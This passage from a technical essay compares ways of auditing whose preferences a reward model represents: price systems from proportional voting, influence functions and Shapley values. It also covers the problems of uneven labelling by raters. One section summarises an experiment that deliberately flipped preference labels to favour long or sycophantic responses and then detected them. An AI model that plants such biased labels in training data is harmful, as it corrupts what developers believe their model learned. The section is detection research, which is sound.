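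| Phragmms (a newer relative of Phragmén's rule) | −0.12 | 0 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule (used by Polkadot) | −0.16 | 0 |
| Method of Equal Shares | −0.17 | 0 |

The gap shows differences that other measures miss. The sequential version of Thiele's rule satisfied EJR+ in all 496 elections, but its committees were priceable in only 327. Approval voting and Phragmén's rule agreed on about 263 of the 300 winners on average, yet their gaps differed greatly. A committee can share most of its members with one that has a much smaller gap and still leave some voters with a great deal of unused power.

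If a reward model's developer had announced how much weight each rater should have, an auditor could enter those weights as budgets and check whether the model's verdicts were consistent with them, without trying to infer anything about hidden influence.

Gaps from audits of different sizes aren't comparable. On Polkadot, Boehmer, Brill and colleagues found that increasing the committee from 200 to 400 seats reduced approval voting's average gap from 9.4 to 3.5, probably because the extra seats reached voters who had been left out. But in an audit where three raters always beat a fourth, the gap with equal budgets grows from 1 after six pairs to 19 after 60.

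In *Proportional Representation in Practice*, Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) propose another score for ranked ballots. A committee's score is the lowest price at which it is priceable, divided by $n/k$, the number of voters per seat. Every committee has such a price because they let winners collect less than the full price. More proportional committees have lower scores.

They tried this on 1,070 Scottish council elections, most of them for three or four seats. Scotland's official method, the single transferable vote, achieved the best possible score in 870 elections. Sequential ranked-choice voting did so in 586, even though it lets a group with just over half the votes take every seat. Bardal and colleagues found that voters rarely formed large, united groups, which helps explain why such a rule often does little visible harm. A majoritarian reward model could similarly look proportional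 if its raters mostly agree. An auditor could check for this by scoring simple majority verdicts on the same ballots. If those score just as well, a good result for the reward model shows little about how it handles disagreement.

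## How do price systems compare with influence functions and Shapley values?

A price system starts from a model's verdicts and works out whom they represent, whereas most research on crediting training data starts from the data and estimates how they changed the model. The simplest such method, leave-one-out, deletes one rater's comparisons, retrains the model, and checks what changes. It requires a training run for every rater and gives no credit to people whose labels only repeat those of others. Influence functions avoid the retraining, while Shapley values share credit among people with similar data.

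### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. Min and colleagues apply it to reward models with the formula

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell(d;\theta)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on comparison $d$, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a validation set of trusted comparisons, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

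The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last gradient is the push that comparison $d$ exerts on the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a parameter change, which is smaller in directions where the other data constrain the parameters more tightly. The first gradient converts the parameter change into a change in validation loss. A positive score means the comparison makes the model worse on the trusted examples, and a negative score means it helps. An auditor could replace the validation loss with another quantity, such as the score gap on one audit pair.

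To score a rater, the auditor adds up the scores of that rater's comparisons, $D_i$:

$$\mathcal{I}(\text{rater } i) = \sum_{d \in D_i} \mathcal{I}(d).$$

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether summing the influences of individual examples predicts the effect of removing a whole group. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets, built 1,700 groups for each, and compared the predictions with the results of retraining. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 or higher, even for groups as large as a quarter of the data. However, the predicted effects were usually too small, and the theory doesn't guarantee a high correlation in general.

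They also scored the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences in MultiNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation with retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. The correlation is good evidence that summed scores can work for individual people, but it comes from logistic regression, which is much simpler than a reward model built on a large neural network.

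### Finding biased comparisons

Min and colleagues tested influence functions on reward models by biasing some of the labels in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17 percent to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with the user. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and scored each comparison against trusted examples whose preferred responses were concise or free of sycophancy.

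A randomly chosen flipped comparison scored higher than an unflipped one about 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Other detectors that ranked comparisons by a score reached about 60 percent. In the original data, people found 47 mislabelled comparisons among the 100 most suspicious, compared with 13 among 100 chosen at random. They judged 38 of the other suspicious labels correct and 15 to be ties, so a high score is a reason to check a label rather than delete it.

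The choice of trusted examples matters a great deal. Fifty were enough to detect bias, but the detection rate fell to 62 percent when they came from a different dataset. The choice also depends on whose judgment the examples should represent. Coyne argues that testing raters against gold-standard labels fits the view that raters extend the designers' judgment, but makes little sense if raters have authority of their own. If the trusted examples reflect the majority's taste, a sincere dissenter will look like a source of errors.

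Most of this research scores comparisons, not people. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses the scores to filter out noisy comparisons, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reduces a reward model's biases by reweighting individual comparisons. Scoring people instead may have advantages. In *ANML*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) found that when bad examples were hard to spot individually, scoring contributors improved their models 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as scoring examples. Their datasets were small and contained no preference comparisons. Their scores also combine data quality with a contributor's reputation, so they don't measure the effect of removing that contributor.

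Influence scores for large neural networks are also unstable. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) reviews research showing that they vary with the random starting point and the order of the training data. One reviewed study recommends trusting a score only if it stays consistent when these change. An auditor who ranks raters after a single training run could be ranking them partly by chance.

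### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work. To apply it, the auditor chooses a function $v(S)$ that gives the value of a model trained only on the data of the raters in group $S$. With $n$ raters in a set $N$, rater $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

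The Shapley value of rater $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins the training set, if raters join one at a time in random order. The values add up to the difference in $v$ between the model trained on everybody's data and the model trained on nobody's. But the formula requires the value of $v$ for every possible group of raters, and each extra rater doubles the number of groups.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid most of that training for methods that adjust a language model directly on preference data. They split UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into nine parts by prompt source. They trained one model on each part, which took nine training runs instead of the 511 needed for a direct calculation. For each model, they measured how much the training raised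 or lowered the log-probability of each response. They then added these changes to estimate what a model trained on any combination of parts would do.

The addition is exact if the developer trains on the sources one after another, starting each stage from the latest model, and every stage reaches its ideal solution. In tests with four families of language model, the estimates differed from real sequential training by at most twice as much as repeated training runs differed from each other. Three reward models then scored the responses that each combination favoured. Their scores broadly agreed on which sources helped, although one model's results differed for ShareGPT and UltraChat.

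These values credit collections of prompts rather than raters, and they use reward models only to evaluate a language model. The shortcut also depends on sequential training. Suppose two sources each prefer one response to another 75 percent of the time. Training on both together should produce a score gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, because the combined preference is still 75 percent. In the idealised sequential procedure, each source adds its own $\log 3$, which doubles the gap. The shortcut also assumes that each source alone determines how the model should compare any two responses, which a rater who has judged only a few prompts can't do.

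No one seems to have published Shapley values for the individual raters of a reward model since then. An older study, *WeShap* (2024), comes fairly close in that it values labelling functions, which are rules that label data automatically, by their effect on a classifier's accuracy. A more recent theoretical result suggests what to expect with many raters. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that, with $I$ contributors, a contributor's value is close to

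$$\frac{n_i\, c_i}{\bar n} \cdot \frac{1}{I}\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{I-1}\Big),$$

where $n_i$ is the size of the contributor's dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how far the data differ from the average in a direction that improves the model. The result assumes that the model's value changes smoothly with the mix of data, so it suits score gaps better than verdicts, which can flip suddenly.

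If a rater's labels match the average, $c_i$ is zero, leaving only a smaller remainder. In a large pool, Shapley values therefore mainly separate raters who pull the model in a useful direction from those who pull it the other way. A price system has no such bias against typical raters, who often agree with the model and so help pay for many of its verdicts.

### One verdict decided 3 to 1

Suppose three raters prefer response A and one prefers response B. Pooled training scores A $\log 3$ higher than B. The table shows how each method divides the credit for A's higher score.

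| Method | What it explains | Each majority rater | Dissenter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | the verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence function | the score gap | +0.33 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | the verdict | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal Split payments | whose preference the verdict meets | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives every rater 0 because A still wins without any one of them. If the vote were 2 to 1, deleting a majority rater would produce a tie, so each majority rater would score 0.50. A rater's score can therefore drop to zero because another person agrees with them.

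For the Shapley value, let $v(S)$ be 1 if most of group $S$ prefers A, 0 if most prefer B, and 1/2 for a tie or an empty group. The dissenter lowers $v$ by 1/2 when joining first or second and has no effect when joining third or fourth, which averages to −0.25. The full group's value is 1/2 higher than the empty group's, so the three majority raters' values must sum to 0.75, or +0.25 each. If the empty group's value is set to 0 instead of 1/2, the values become +0.375 for each majority rater and −0.125 for the dissenter.

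The influence scores measure how each label affects the size of A's lead. The model gives A a 75 percent chance of winning, so its prediction error is three times as large on the dissenter's label as on a majority label, and the dissenter's label has three times the effect. Dividing each influence score by the number of comparisons gives an effect of +1/3 for each majority label and −1 for the dissenter's. The effects of all the labels sum to zero, as they always do at the exact minimum of a loss with no penalty on large parameters, so influence scores should not be read as shares of the model.

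Adding influence scores can also give the wrong answer for a group. Based on the sum, deleting all three majority raters would reduce A's lead by 1, leaving A ahead by 0.10. But only the dissenter's label would remain, so B would win. This is an extreme example of the underestimation that Koh and colleagues observed.

Under Equal Split, the three majority raters pay 1/3 each. The dissenter pays nothing and keeps 1/3, so all four have the same budget. This is reasonable for one verdict, since somebody has to lose. Over 60 such pairs, each majority rater's budget grows to 20 while the dissenter's is at most 1, as in the earlier example. The Shapley values grow to +15 and −15, because they add across pairs. Residual stability makes a price system sensitive to whether the same person keeps losing.

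### Equal Split is also a Shapley value

Equal Split's payments are Shapley values for a different choice of $v$, where $v(S)$ is the number of the model's verdicts that at least one rater in $S$ wants. When raters arrive in random order, the first supporter of a verdict gets all the credit for it. Each supporter is equally likely to arrive first, so each gets an equal share on average.

Equal Split and causal Shapley values use the same averaging. Computing $v(S)$ for a causal Shapley value requires training a model on the group's data, while for Equal Split the auditor only has to look at the group's ballots. Equal Split can't record opposition because a new rater can add to the list of verdicts that somebody wants but can never remove one, so no payment is negative. An auditor who wants to show opposition can list the verdicts that went against each rater next to the payments.

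Duplicate raters are a problem for both versions. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) show that someone can increase their total Shapley value by copying their data and posing as two people. Their result applies to games in which newcomers add less as the group grows and copies add nothing. For example, if two people hold the same useful data, each gets half the credit. If one of them poses as two people, the credit is split three ways and the copier gets two-thirds.

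Equal Split fits this description exactly, since a second copy of a ballot adds no verdicts to the list. If one majority rater in the 3-to-1 example opens a second account, that person's payments rise from 0.33 to 0.50. The causal Shapley value also rises, from 0.25 to 0.35, but in that case the copy changes the training data and so has some effect on what the model learns.

Han and colleagues also consider the Banzhaf value, which gives every group equal weight instead of averaging over orders of arrival. In the games they study, copying data once doesn't increase a person's total Banzhaf value. But Banzhaf values don't always add up to the total, so they can't replace payments that must cover the price of each verdict. If the auditor applied them to the ballots in the 3-to-1 example, each majority rater would get 0.25, leaving a quarter of the price unpaid.

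Matching ballots alone don't show whether two accounts belong to one person or to two people who agree. Two people should get more combined credit than one, so an auditor has to check identities separately, whichever attribution method they use.

### What each method requires

MultiPref, the public preference dataset with rater IDs, has 227 raters in its training data, according to *RE-PO* (2025). The next table uses that number to compare how much computation each method needs.

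| Method | What the auditor needs | Extra training runs for 227 raters | Can show opposition? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | training data and the training process | 227 | yes, if deletion changes the result | yes |
| Influence functions | training data and the model's gradients | 0 | yes | approximately |
| Shapley values | training data and the training process | about $2 \times 10^{68}$ for exact values | yes | yes, averaged over hypothetical groups |
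| Price system | ballots and verdicts | 0 | no | no |

Sampling random orders reduces the computation needed for Shapley values but still requires training a model for each new group. Influence functions require much less computation. Using compressed gradients, Min and colleagues processed 100,000 comparisons in about 11 hours and then calculated the scores in 92 seconds. The error in their approximation may grow with the size of the model.

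Equal Split takes only simple arithmetic, but collecting the ballots can take a lot of work. If all 227 raters judged 200 audit pairs, they would make 45,400 judgments. Causal methods reuse the labels that raters have already provided.

Access may matter more than compute. Unlike price systems, causal methods usually need the developer's cooperation, and a developer who pays raters by their scores has an interest in the results. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* studies the case where such a developer manipulates the attribution. A developer can also cheat with a price system, for example by choosing easy audit pairs, but an outsider can choose the pairs instead.

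All four methods require records of who made which judgment. *BA-DPO* (2026), which estimates individual raters' biases, recommends treating rater IDs and these estimates as personal data. The same caution should apply to budgets, because a list of a rater's payments can reveal their opinions on sensitive questions.

### Credit for data that had no effect

The main objection to using price systems here is that they can credit someone who had no effect on the model. Suppose the developer threw away one majority rater's labels before training. The remaining raters split 2 to 1, so A still wins. The excluded rater's causal Shapley value is 0, because that is the value for anyone who never changes the outcome. Equal Split still records a payment of 1/3, because it depends on the rater's audit ballot and not on what happened in training. It would also record a payment for someone who had never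 labelled any training data.

The best reply is that a price system measures whether the model represents raters' preferences, regardless of how it came to agree with them. The excluded rater got the verdict they wanted, so it would be a mistake to count them as unrepresented when checking whether the model neglects certain people's preferences.

This reply is right, but it limits what an auditor can claim. Boehmer and colleagues interpret a larger payment as a sign that a voter was more critical to a candidate's selection. That interpretation is easier to accept in an election, where the explanation uses the same ballots as the count. A reward model is trained on labels and audited afterwards with ballots that may have little to do with those labels. It would be misleading to tell the excluded rater that they "contributed" a third of a verdict. An auditor could say instead that the verdict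 matches the preferences of three raters and that the price system charges each of them a third of the verdict's price.

The reverse can happen too. A rater's labels on one set of prompts may change the model's verdicts on quite different prompts, since a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. If the rater dislikes the resulting verdicts, a price system shows no payment for them, but influence functions can detect that the rater helped to cause them.

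An auditor could also combine the two approaches by measuring how much a rater's data improve the model's agreement with that rater. Koh and colleagues study a similar measure, the increase in loss on a group's own examples when those examples are removed from training. If a rater has a small budget and their data barely improve the model's agreement with them, more labels from that person probably won't help, and the developer may need to change how it combines everyone's labels.

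### A test with planted weights

Researchers could compare the methods by secretly giving some raters more weight in training and checking which methods detect it. The earlier weight-recovery experiment did this for elections with a proportional voting rule, but nobody seems to have done it for price systems with a trained reward model.

| Training weights | Score gap | Shapley values | Influence on the gap | Payments |
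|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone 1 | 1.10 | majority +0.25 each, dissenter −0.25 | majority +0.33 each, dissenter −1 | majority 0.33 each |
| dissenter 2, others 1 | 0.41 | majority +0.33 each, dissenter −0.50 | majority +0.33 each, dissenter −1 | majority 0.33 each |
| one majority rater 0, others 1 | 0.69 | that rater 0, other two +0.42 each, dissenter −0.33 | that rater 0, other two +0.50 each, dissenter −1 | majority 0.33 each |

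The payments are the same in every row because the verdict is the same. More surprisingly, doubling the dissenter's weight doesn't change any of the influence scores. The score gap is the logarithm of the majority's total weight divided by the dissenter's, so a 1 percent change in the dissenter's weight has the same effect on the gap whatever the weight was. Shapley values do change, but only because whoever retrains the model has to apply the hidden weights each time. The ratio of the two sides' weights can be calculated from the score gap, but a price system uses only the verdict.

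A useful experiment would therefore compare each method with more than one correct answer. It could work as follows:

1. Simulate raters who give different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity, as Min and colleagues did with one expert and one non-expert. Simulated raters can judge every audit pair, so there are no missing ballots.
2. Give each rater a training weight, such as 0, 1, 2 or 4, and multiply the loss on that rater's comparisons by it. In some runs, give similar weights to raters with similar opinions. In others, assign the weights at random.
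3. Train several reward models for each set of weights, changing only the random seed, to measure how much the results vary by chance.
4. Calculate influence scores, sampled Shapley values and recovered budgets. Record which methods had access to the hidden weights, since using them to retrain gives away part of the answer.
5. Compare the results with the planted weights, with the actual effect of deleting each rater, and with how often the model agrees with each rater on new pairs.

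The researchers could then repeat the test on MultiPref. Real raters differ in reliability as well as opinion, and *RE-PO* estimated that most of MultiPref's raters were highly reliable but that a smaller group deserved less weight. Assigning new random weights in every run would keep those differences from being mistaken for the effect of the weights. But an average rater supplies less than half a percent of the comparisons, so the effect of any one person may be too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of changing a whole group's weights would be easier to detect.

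Influence functions should be best at predicting the effect of deleting a rater. As in the election experiment, recovered budgets should follow the planted weights more closely when raters with similar opinions have similar weights. If budgets follow the planted weights no better than the rate at which the model agrees with each rater, there would be little reason to use a price system to detect hidden weights.

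## Do equal budgets hold when some raters label far more than others?

Ordinary pooled training gives raters different weights by default, as the planted-weight test does on purpose. Each label adds one term to the loss, so a rater with 1,000 labels has ten times the weight of a rater with 100 unless the developer corrects for it. An equal-budget price system gives both raters the same budget, so a large difference in label counts could easily make a reward model's verdicts fail the equal-budget test.

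### How uneven is the labelling?

Descriptions of preference datasets usually give only totals, which hide the differences between raters. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiPref as 10,461 pairs with four labels each from a pool of 227 raters, an average of about 184 labels per rater.

Such totals may not describe the data a model learns from. About 1,000 people worked on HelpSteer2, but according to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor and the research team threw out about half the annotations, including those of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Without rater IDs, outsiders can't count how many of the remaining labels came from each person. The six HelpSteer2 "annotators" in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* are positions in the annotation records, and many people may have filled each one.

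MultiPref's raters appear to differ a lot in how many pairs they labelled. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* traces the dataset's lowest reliability scores mainly to raters who labelled very few pairs. Counting the labels under each rater ID in the dataset would give the full distribution.

The average number of annotations per rater can be far from what a typical rater contributes. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled sentiment, emotion and bias in Icelandic blog comments. They averaged 113.7 annotations each, but the median was only 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most about 12 percent of the total. This isn't preference data, and a project that assigns fixed quotas could have a much more even distribution.

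### Ten raters and 1,900 labels

Suppose ten raters compare long responses with short ones. One rater always prefers the long response and gives 1,000 labels. The other nine always prefer the short response and give 100 labels each. All ten label the same mix of prompts, and the reward model learns a single score gap between long and short responses.

The prolific rater holds 1,000 of the 1,900 labels, or 52.6 percent. Pooled training therefore scores long responses higher by

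$$\ln\frac{1000}{900} \approx 0.105,$$

and the model's verdicts go against nine of its ten raters. If each rater counted equally, the ratio would be 1 to 9 and short responses would lead by $\ln 9$, or about 2.20.

Suppose an auditor tests the pooled model on ten pairs of this kind. The prolific rater wins all ten and pays 10. The other nine all support the same losing responses, so residual stability limits their combined budget to at most 1, or an average of 1/9 each. The prolific rater's budget is therefore at least 90 times the others' average, although that rater gave only ten times as many labels as each of them.

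The next table changes only the number of labels from the prolific rater.

| Labels from the prolific rater | Share of all labels | Lead of long responses | Prolific rater's budget, relative to the average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | −2.20 | at most 0.9 |
| 899 | just under 50% | −0.001 | at most 0.9 |
| 901 | just over 50% | +0.001 | at least 90 |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | +0.105 | at least 90 |
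| 9,000 | 90.9% | +2.30 | at least 90 |

Increasing the number of labels from 899 to 901 raises the ratio a hundredfold, but increasing it further to 9,000 leaves the bound unchanged. Verdicts are all-or-nothing, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 2.30. An auditor can use recovered budgets to see who gets the verdicts they want, but not how much data anyone supplied.

The jump would probably be smoother with real raters. The example also assumes the model learns the gap exactly, but with a lead as small as 0.105, the random seed or the order of the training data could decide which side wins.

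### Combining labels before training

Many developers merge the labels on each pair before training, which changes how the number of labels a rater gives affects their weight. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained models both on merged labels and on every label separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts the votes for each response, treats a tie as half a vote for both, and trains on the resulting fraction without regard to who voted. When every pair has four labels, as in MultiPref, each label makes up a quarter of its pair's fraction, so a rater's weight still grows with the number of pairs they labelled.

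Merging can make the imbalance worse when pairs have different numbers of labels. Suppose all ten raters label the same 100 pairs, and the prolific rater then labels another 900 alone. If the developer keeps the majority's choice on each pair, the other nine raters decide 100 pairs and the prolific rater decides 900. Long responses then lead by $\ln 9$, or 2.20, instead of 0.105. Training on vote fractions raises the lead to 2.31. Both methods give every pair the same weight, whether one rater labeled it or ten did.

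Merging can also remove a dissenter's labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three most similar and averaged them. If four raters give −3, 1, 2 and 2, the −3 is discarded. It also dropped any pair whose three most similar ratings differed by more than two points. Someone with unusual tastes could therefore label thousands of pairs and have little weight in training. An auditor should count the labels used in the loss, after any merging and filtering.

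### When influence does add up

Under some conditions, each rater's influence is exactly proportional to their share of the labels. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove this for a quantity they call impact. For a pair $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of its two responses. A model with parameters $\theta$ has the impact

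$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big].$$

The term in brackets measures how far the model's choice departs from a coin flip, and which features it favours. Compared with choosing at random, the model's benefit to a rater $n$ with preferences $\theta_n$ is $\theta_n^\top \psi(\theta)$. The impact vector $\psi(\theta)$ and a rater's preferences are therefore enough to work out how the model affects that rater.

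The result for pooled training is

$$\psi(\hat\theta) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, \psi(\theta_n),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted model and $\lambda_n$ is rater $n$'s share of the labels. In words, the pooled model's impact is the average of the impacts that each rater's own model would have, weighted by labelling share. It holds when:

- a weighted sum of fixed features describes each rater's preferences, and raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities
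- training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, with no penalty on large parameters and enough data to reveal the true label frequencies
- the model faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training
- each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every pair
- the model also chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a response with a slightly higher score wins only slightly more often

The proof uses the same balancing that makes pooled training follow Borda scores. At the minimum, the model's predicted choice rates match the raters' actual choice rates when both are weighted by the features and averaged over pairs. The actual rate on each pair is the average of the raters' rates, weighted by their labelling shares. Subtracting one half from both sides turns the rates into impacts.

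In the ten-rater example, let $\alpha_z = 1$ for long over short. A model that always picks the long response has an impact of +1/2, and one that always picks the short response has an impact of −1/2. These raters always choose the same way, a limiting case that Wojtowicz and colleagues treat separately, but the averaging still works. The prolific rater contributes $\frac{10}{19} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = 0.263$, and each of the others contributes $-\frac{1}{19} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = -0.026$, so the sizes of their contributions are in the same 10 to 1 ratio as their label counts. The contributions add up to 0.026, so the model picks the long response 52.6 percent of the time, as if it followed a randomly drawn label from the 1,900 for each prompt.

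If the model always picks the higher-scoring response, its impact is +1/2. The ten contributions still sum to 0.026, so they account for only about a nineteenth of it. Averaging probabilities preserves every rater's contribution, but rounding the average up to 1 discards the smaller side and adds its share to the larger one. Price systems explain verdicts, which have already been rounded this way.

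Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the two cases are ends of a range. As all the model's scores are multiplied by a larger common factor, its impact moves towards the winner-only limit. With a gap of 0.105, a factor of 10 raises the long response's chance from 52.6 to 74 percent, and a factor of 50 raises it to 99.5 percent. Reinforcement learning can have this effect because, in the standard theory, a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model in effect divides every score gap by $\beta$. A weaker penalty therefore makes the chatbot follow verdicts more closely and reflect labelling shares less.

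The other conditions can fail too. A penalty on large parameters shifts the impact away from the weighted average. Raters also specialise, so someone with 1 percent of all labels might supply most of those on medicine. The model still matches a random draw of labels, but the draw for each pair is only among the people who labelled that pair, so no single set of shares describes everyone's influence.

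Even when all the conditions hold, a rater's influence depends on more than their share of the labels. A rater who picks long responses 95 percent of the time has an individual impact of 0.45, and one who picks them 60 percent of the time has an impact of 0.10. The first therefore contributes as much with 200 labels as the second does with 900. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters who waver can gain from this by acting as if their preferences were stronger.

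### Giving raters equal weight in training

The simplest correction is to average the loss within each rater before averaging across raters. With $R$ raters, and $n_i$ comparisons in rater $i$'s set $D_i$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{d \in D_i} \ell(d; r).$$

Developers already do something similar for other kinds of groups. *RM-OPD* (2026), a method for training reward models that write out their judgments, stops domains with long judgments from dominating the loss. It multiplies each domain's terms by its target share divided by its observed share. For the ten raters, this method would give each of the prolific rater's labels a weight of 0.19 and every other label 1.9. *RM-OPD* calculates the shares within each small training batch. This would be risky with hundreds of raters, because a rater with only one label in a batch would get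 a full share for it. A developer should therefore calculate rater weights over the whole dataset.

Weighting a comparison's loss has much the same effect as repeating the comparison. Wang and colleagues make this point about their weighted loss, which gives stronger preferences up to three times the weight of slight ones. It raised their reward model's score on the RewardBench test from 91.5 to 92.7. Their weights depended on the strength of the preference, not on the rater, but the result suggests that unequal weights need not make a reward model worse.

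The correction requires rater IDs. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training can reproduce any weighted average of the raters' preferences if a developer can weight individual raters' labels on each pair. If everyone's labels must count the same on every pair, at most one model can fit the resulting choice rates exactly, whichever prompts the developer uses.

### The cost of trusting raters with few labels

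Equal weighting makes the model rely more on people who have given little data. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_d w_d\big)^2}{\sum_d w_d^2},$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of label $d$. It estimates how many equally weighted labels would give an equally precise average, assuming that all labels are independent and equally noisy. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) reports this figure for two ways of weighting responses in reward-model training. Equal weights keep 100 percent of the sample, and more concentrated weights keep less.

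The next table applies the formula to the ten raters. The partial rules reduce the prolific rater's advantage without removing it.

| Rule for a rater's total weight | Prolific rater's weight compared with one other rater's | Lead of long responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 10 to 1 | +0.11 | 1,900 |
| Square root of the number of labels | 3.2 to 1 | −1.05 | 1,479 |
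| Number of labels, capped at 200 | 2 to 1 | −1.50 | 1,287 |
| $n/(n+100)$ for a rater with $n$ labels | 1.8 to 1 | −1.60 | 1,254 |
| Every rater counts equally | 1 to 1 | −2.20 | 1,099 |

A mild correction is enough here, because any rule that gives the prolific rater less than nine times the weight of another rater reverses the result. The cap in the table keeps all 1,000 of the prolific rater's labels and gives each a fifth of its normal weight. Discarding 800 of them would give the same lead but reduce the effective sample size to 1,100.

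Equal weighting reduces the effective sample size much more sharply when a rater has hardly any data. If one of the nine had given a single label, equal weighting would count it as much as the prolific rater's 1,000 labels together, and the effective sample size would fall to about 93. In the Icelandic dataset, equal weighting would leave an effective sample of less than 43 percent of the annotations, and probably far less, because a few people with one or two annotations would greatly reduce it.

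However, effective sample size exaggerates the cost if the aim is to represent people. A thousand labels from one rater reveal a lot about that rater and very little about anyone else. Suppose the ten raters are a random sample from a wider population. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between raters' true average preferences, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single label around its rater's average, and $s_i$ rater $i$'s share of the total weight. The variance of the estimated population average is then

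$$\sum_i s_i^2\Big(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}\Big).$$

This comes to $0.30\tau^2 + \sigma^2/1900$ for pooled training and $0.10\tau^2 + \sigma^2/1099$ for equal weighting. For measuring differences between people, the pooled data are only as informative as about 3.3 equally weighted raters. Equal weighting is more precise when $\tau^2$ exceeds about 0.2 percent of $\sigma^2$. If one rater has a single label, the threshold rises to about 4 percent. Equal weighting is therefore less precise mainly when raters have almost the same preferences, and then it hardly matters whose labels count more.

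The most precise weights are proportional to $n/(n+k)$, where $k = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. They work as a gradual cap, because a rater's weight levels off once their preferences are clear. The fourth rule in the table uses these weights with $k = 100$, so a rater with one label gets about a fiftieth of the weight of a rater with 100 labels. However, the developer has to estimate $k$, which requires enough repeated or comparable judgments to separate noise from real disagreement.

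The problem may be easier to avoid when collecting the data. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied judgments about whether a content moderator should treat two comments alike. In an earlier dataset, people could label as many pairs as they liked, so a few active raters could have supplied most of the labels. Lerner and colleagues instead asked 1,000 people to label 20 pairs each, at a cost of about $4,000.

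They also compared a single classifier that weighted every annotation equally with an ensemble that equally weighted classifiers for different demographic groups. The ensemble was better at predicting the judgments of people at the intersection of several groups. They suggest this may be because the ensemble reduced the influence of groups that supplied more labels. But the evidence is indirect, since a classifier trained on one group's data usually didn't predict that group's judgments better than the other classifiers did.

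Equal weighting per rater also lets people gain weight by opening extra accounts. If the prolific rater splits the 1,000 labels between ten accounts, those accounts have ten shares of the weight against the other raters' nine, and long responses again lead by 0.105. Pooled training doesn't have this weakness, because splitting the labels leaves their total weight unchanged.

### Equal weights do not produce equal budgets

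If every rater in the example counts equally, the nine win all ten audit pairs, which the prolific rater won before the reweighting. Each of the nine then pays 10/9, while the prolific rater may hold at most 1. These budgets are nearly equal only because the audit is short. With 100 pairs, each of the nine pays about 11 on average, and the prolific rater still holds at most 1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found something similar in real data. They fitted individual preferences for 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. They then calculated how these raters would fare under a model that answers each prompt as if it had picked a rater at random, with every rater equally likely. Some raters still did worse than under a model that chose responses at random. Equal weight gives raters an equal say in the average, but those whose preferences differ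 from most others' can still lose more often than they win.

An auditor could instead set budgets in proportion to the number of labels each rater gives, as with the token-weighted votes on Polkadot. This would credit the prolific rater for doing more of the work, but the pooled model gives that rater all ten of ten pairs, which fails under either standard. If the prolific rater's budget is ten times each other rater's, that rater holds 10/19 of the money, and the only split that passes gives five pairs to the prolific rater and five to the other nine. With equal budgets, the only split that passes gives the prolific rater one pair.

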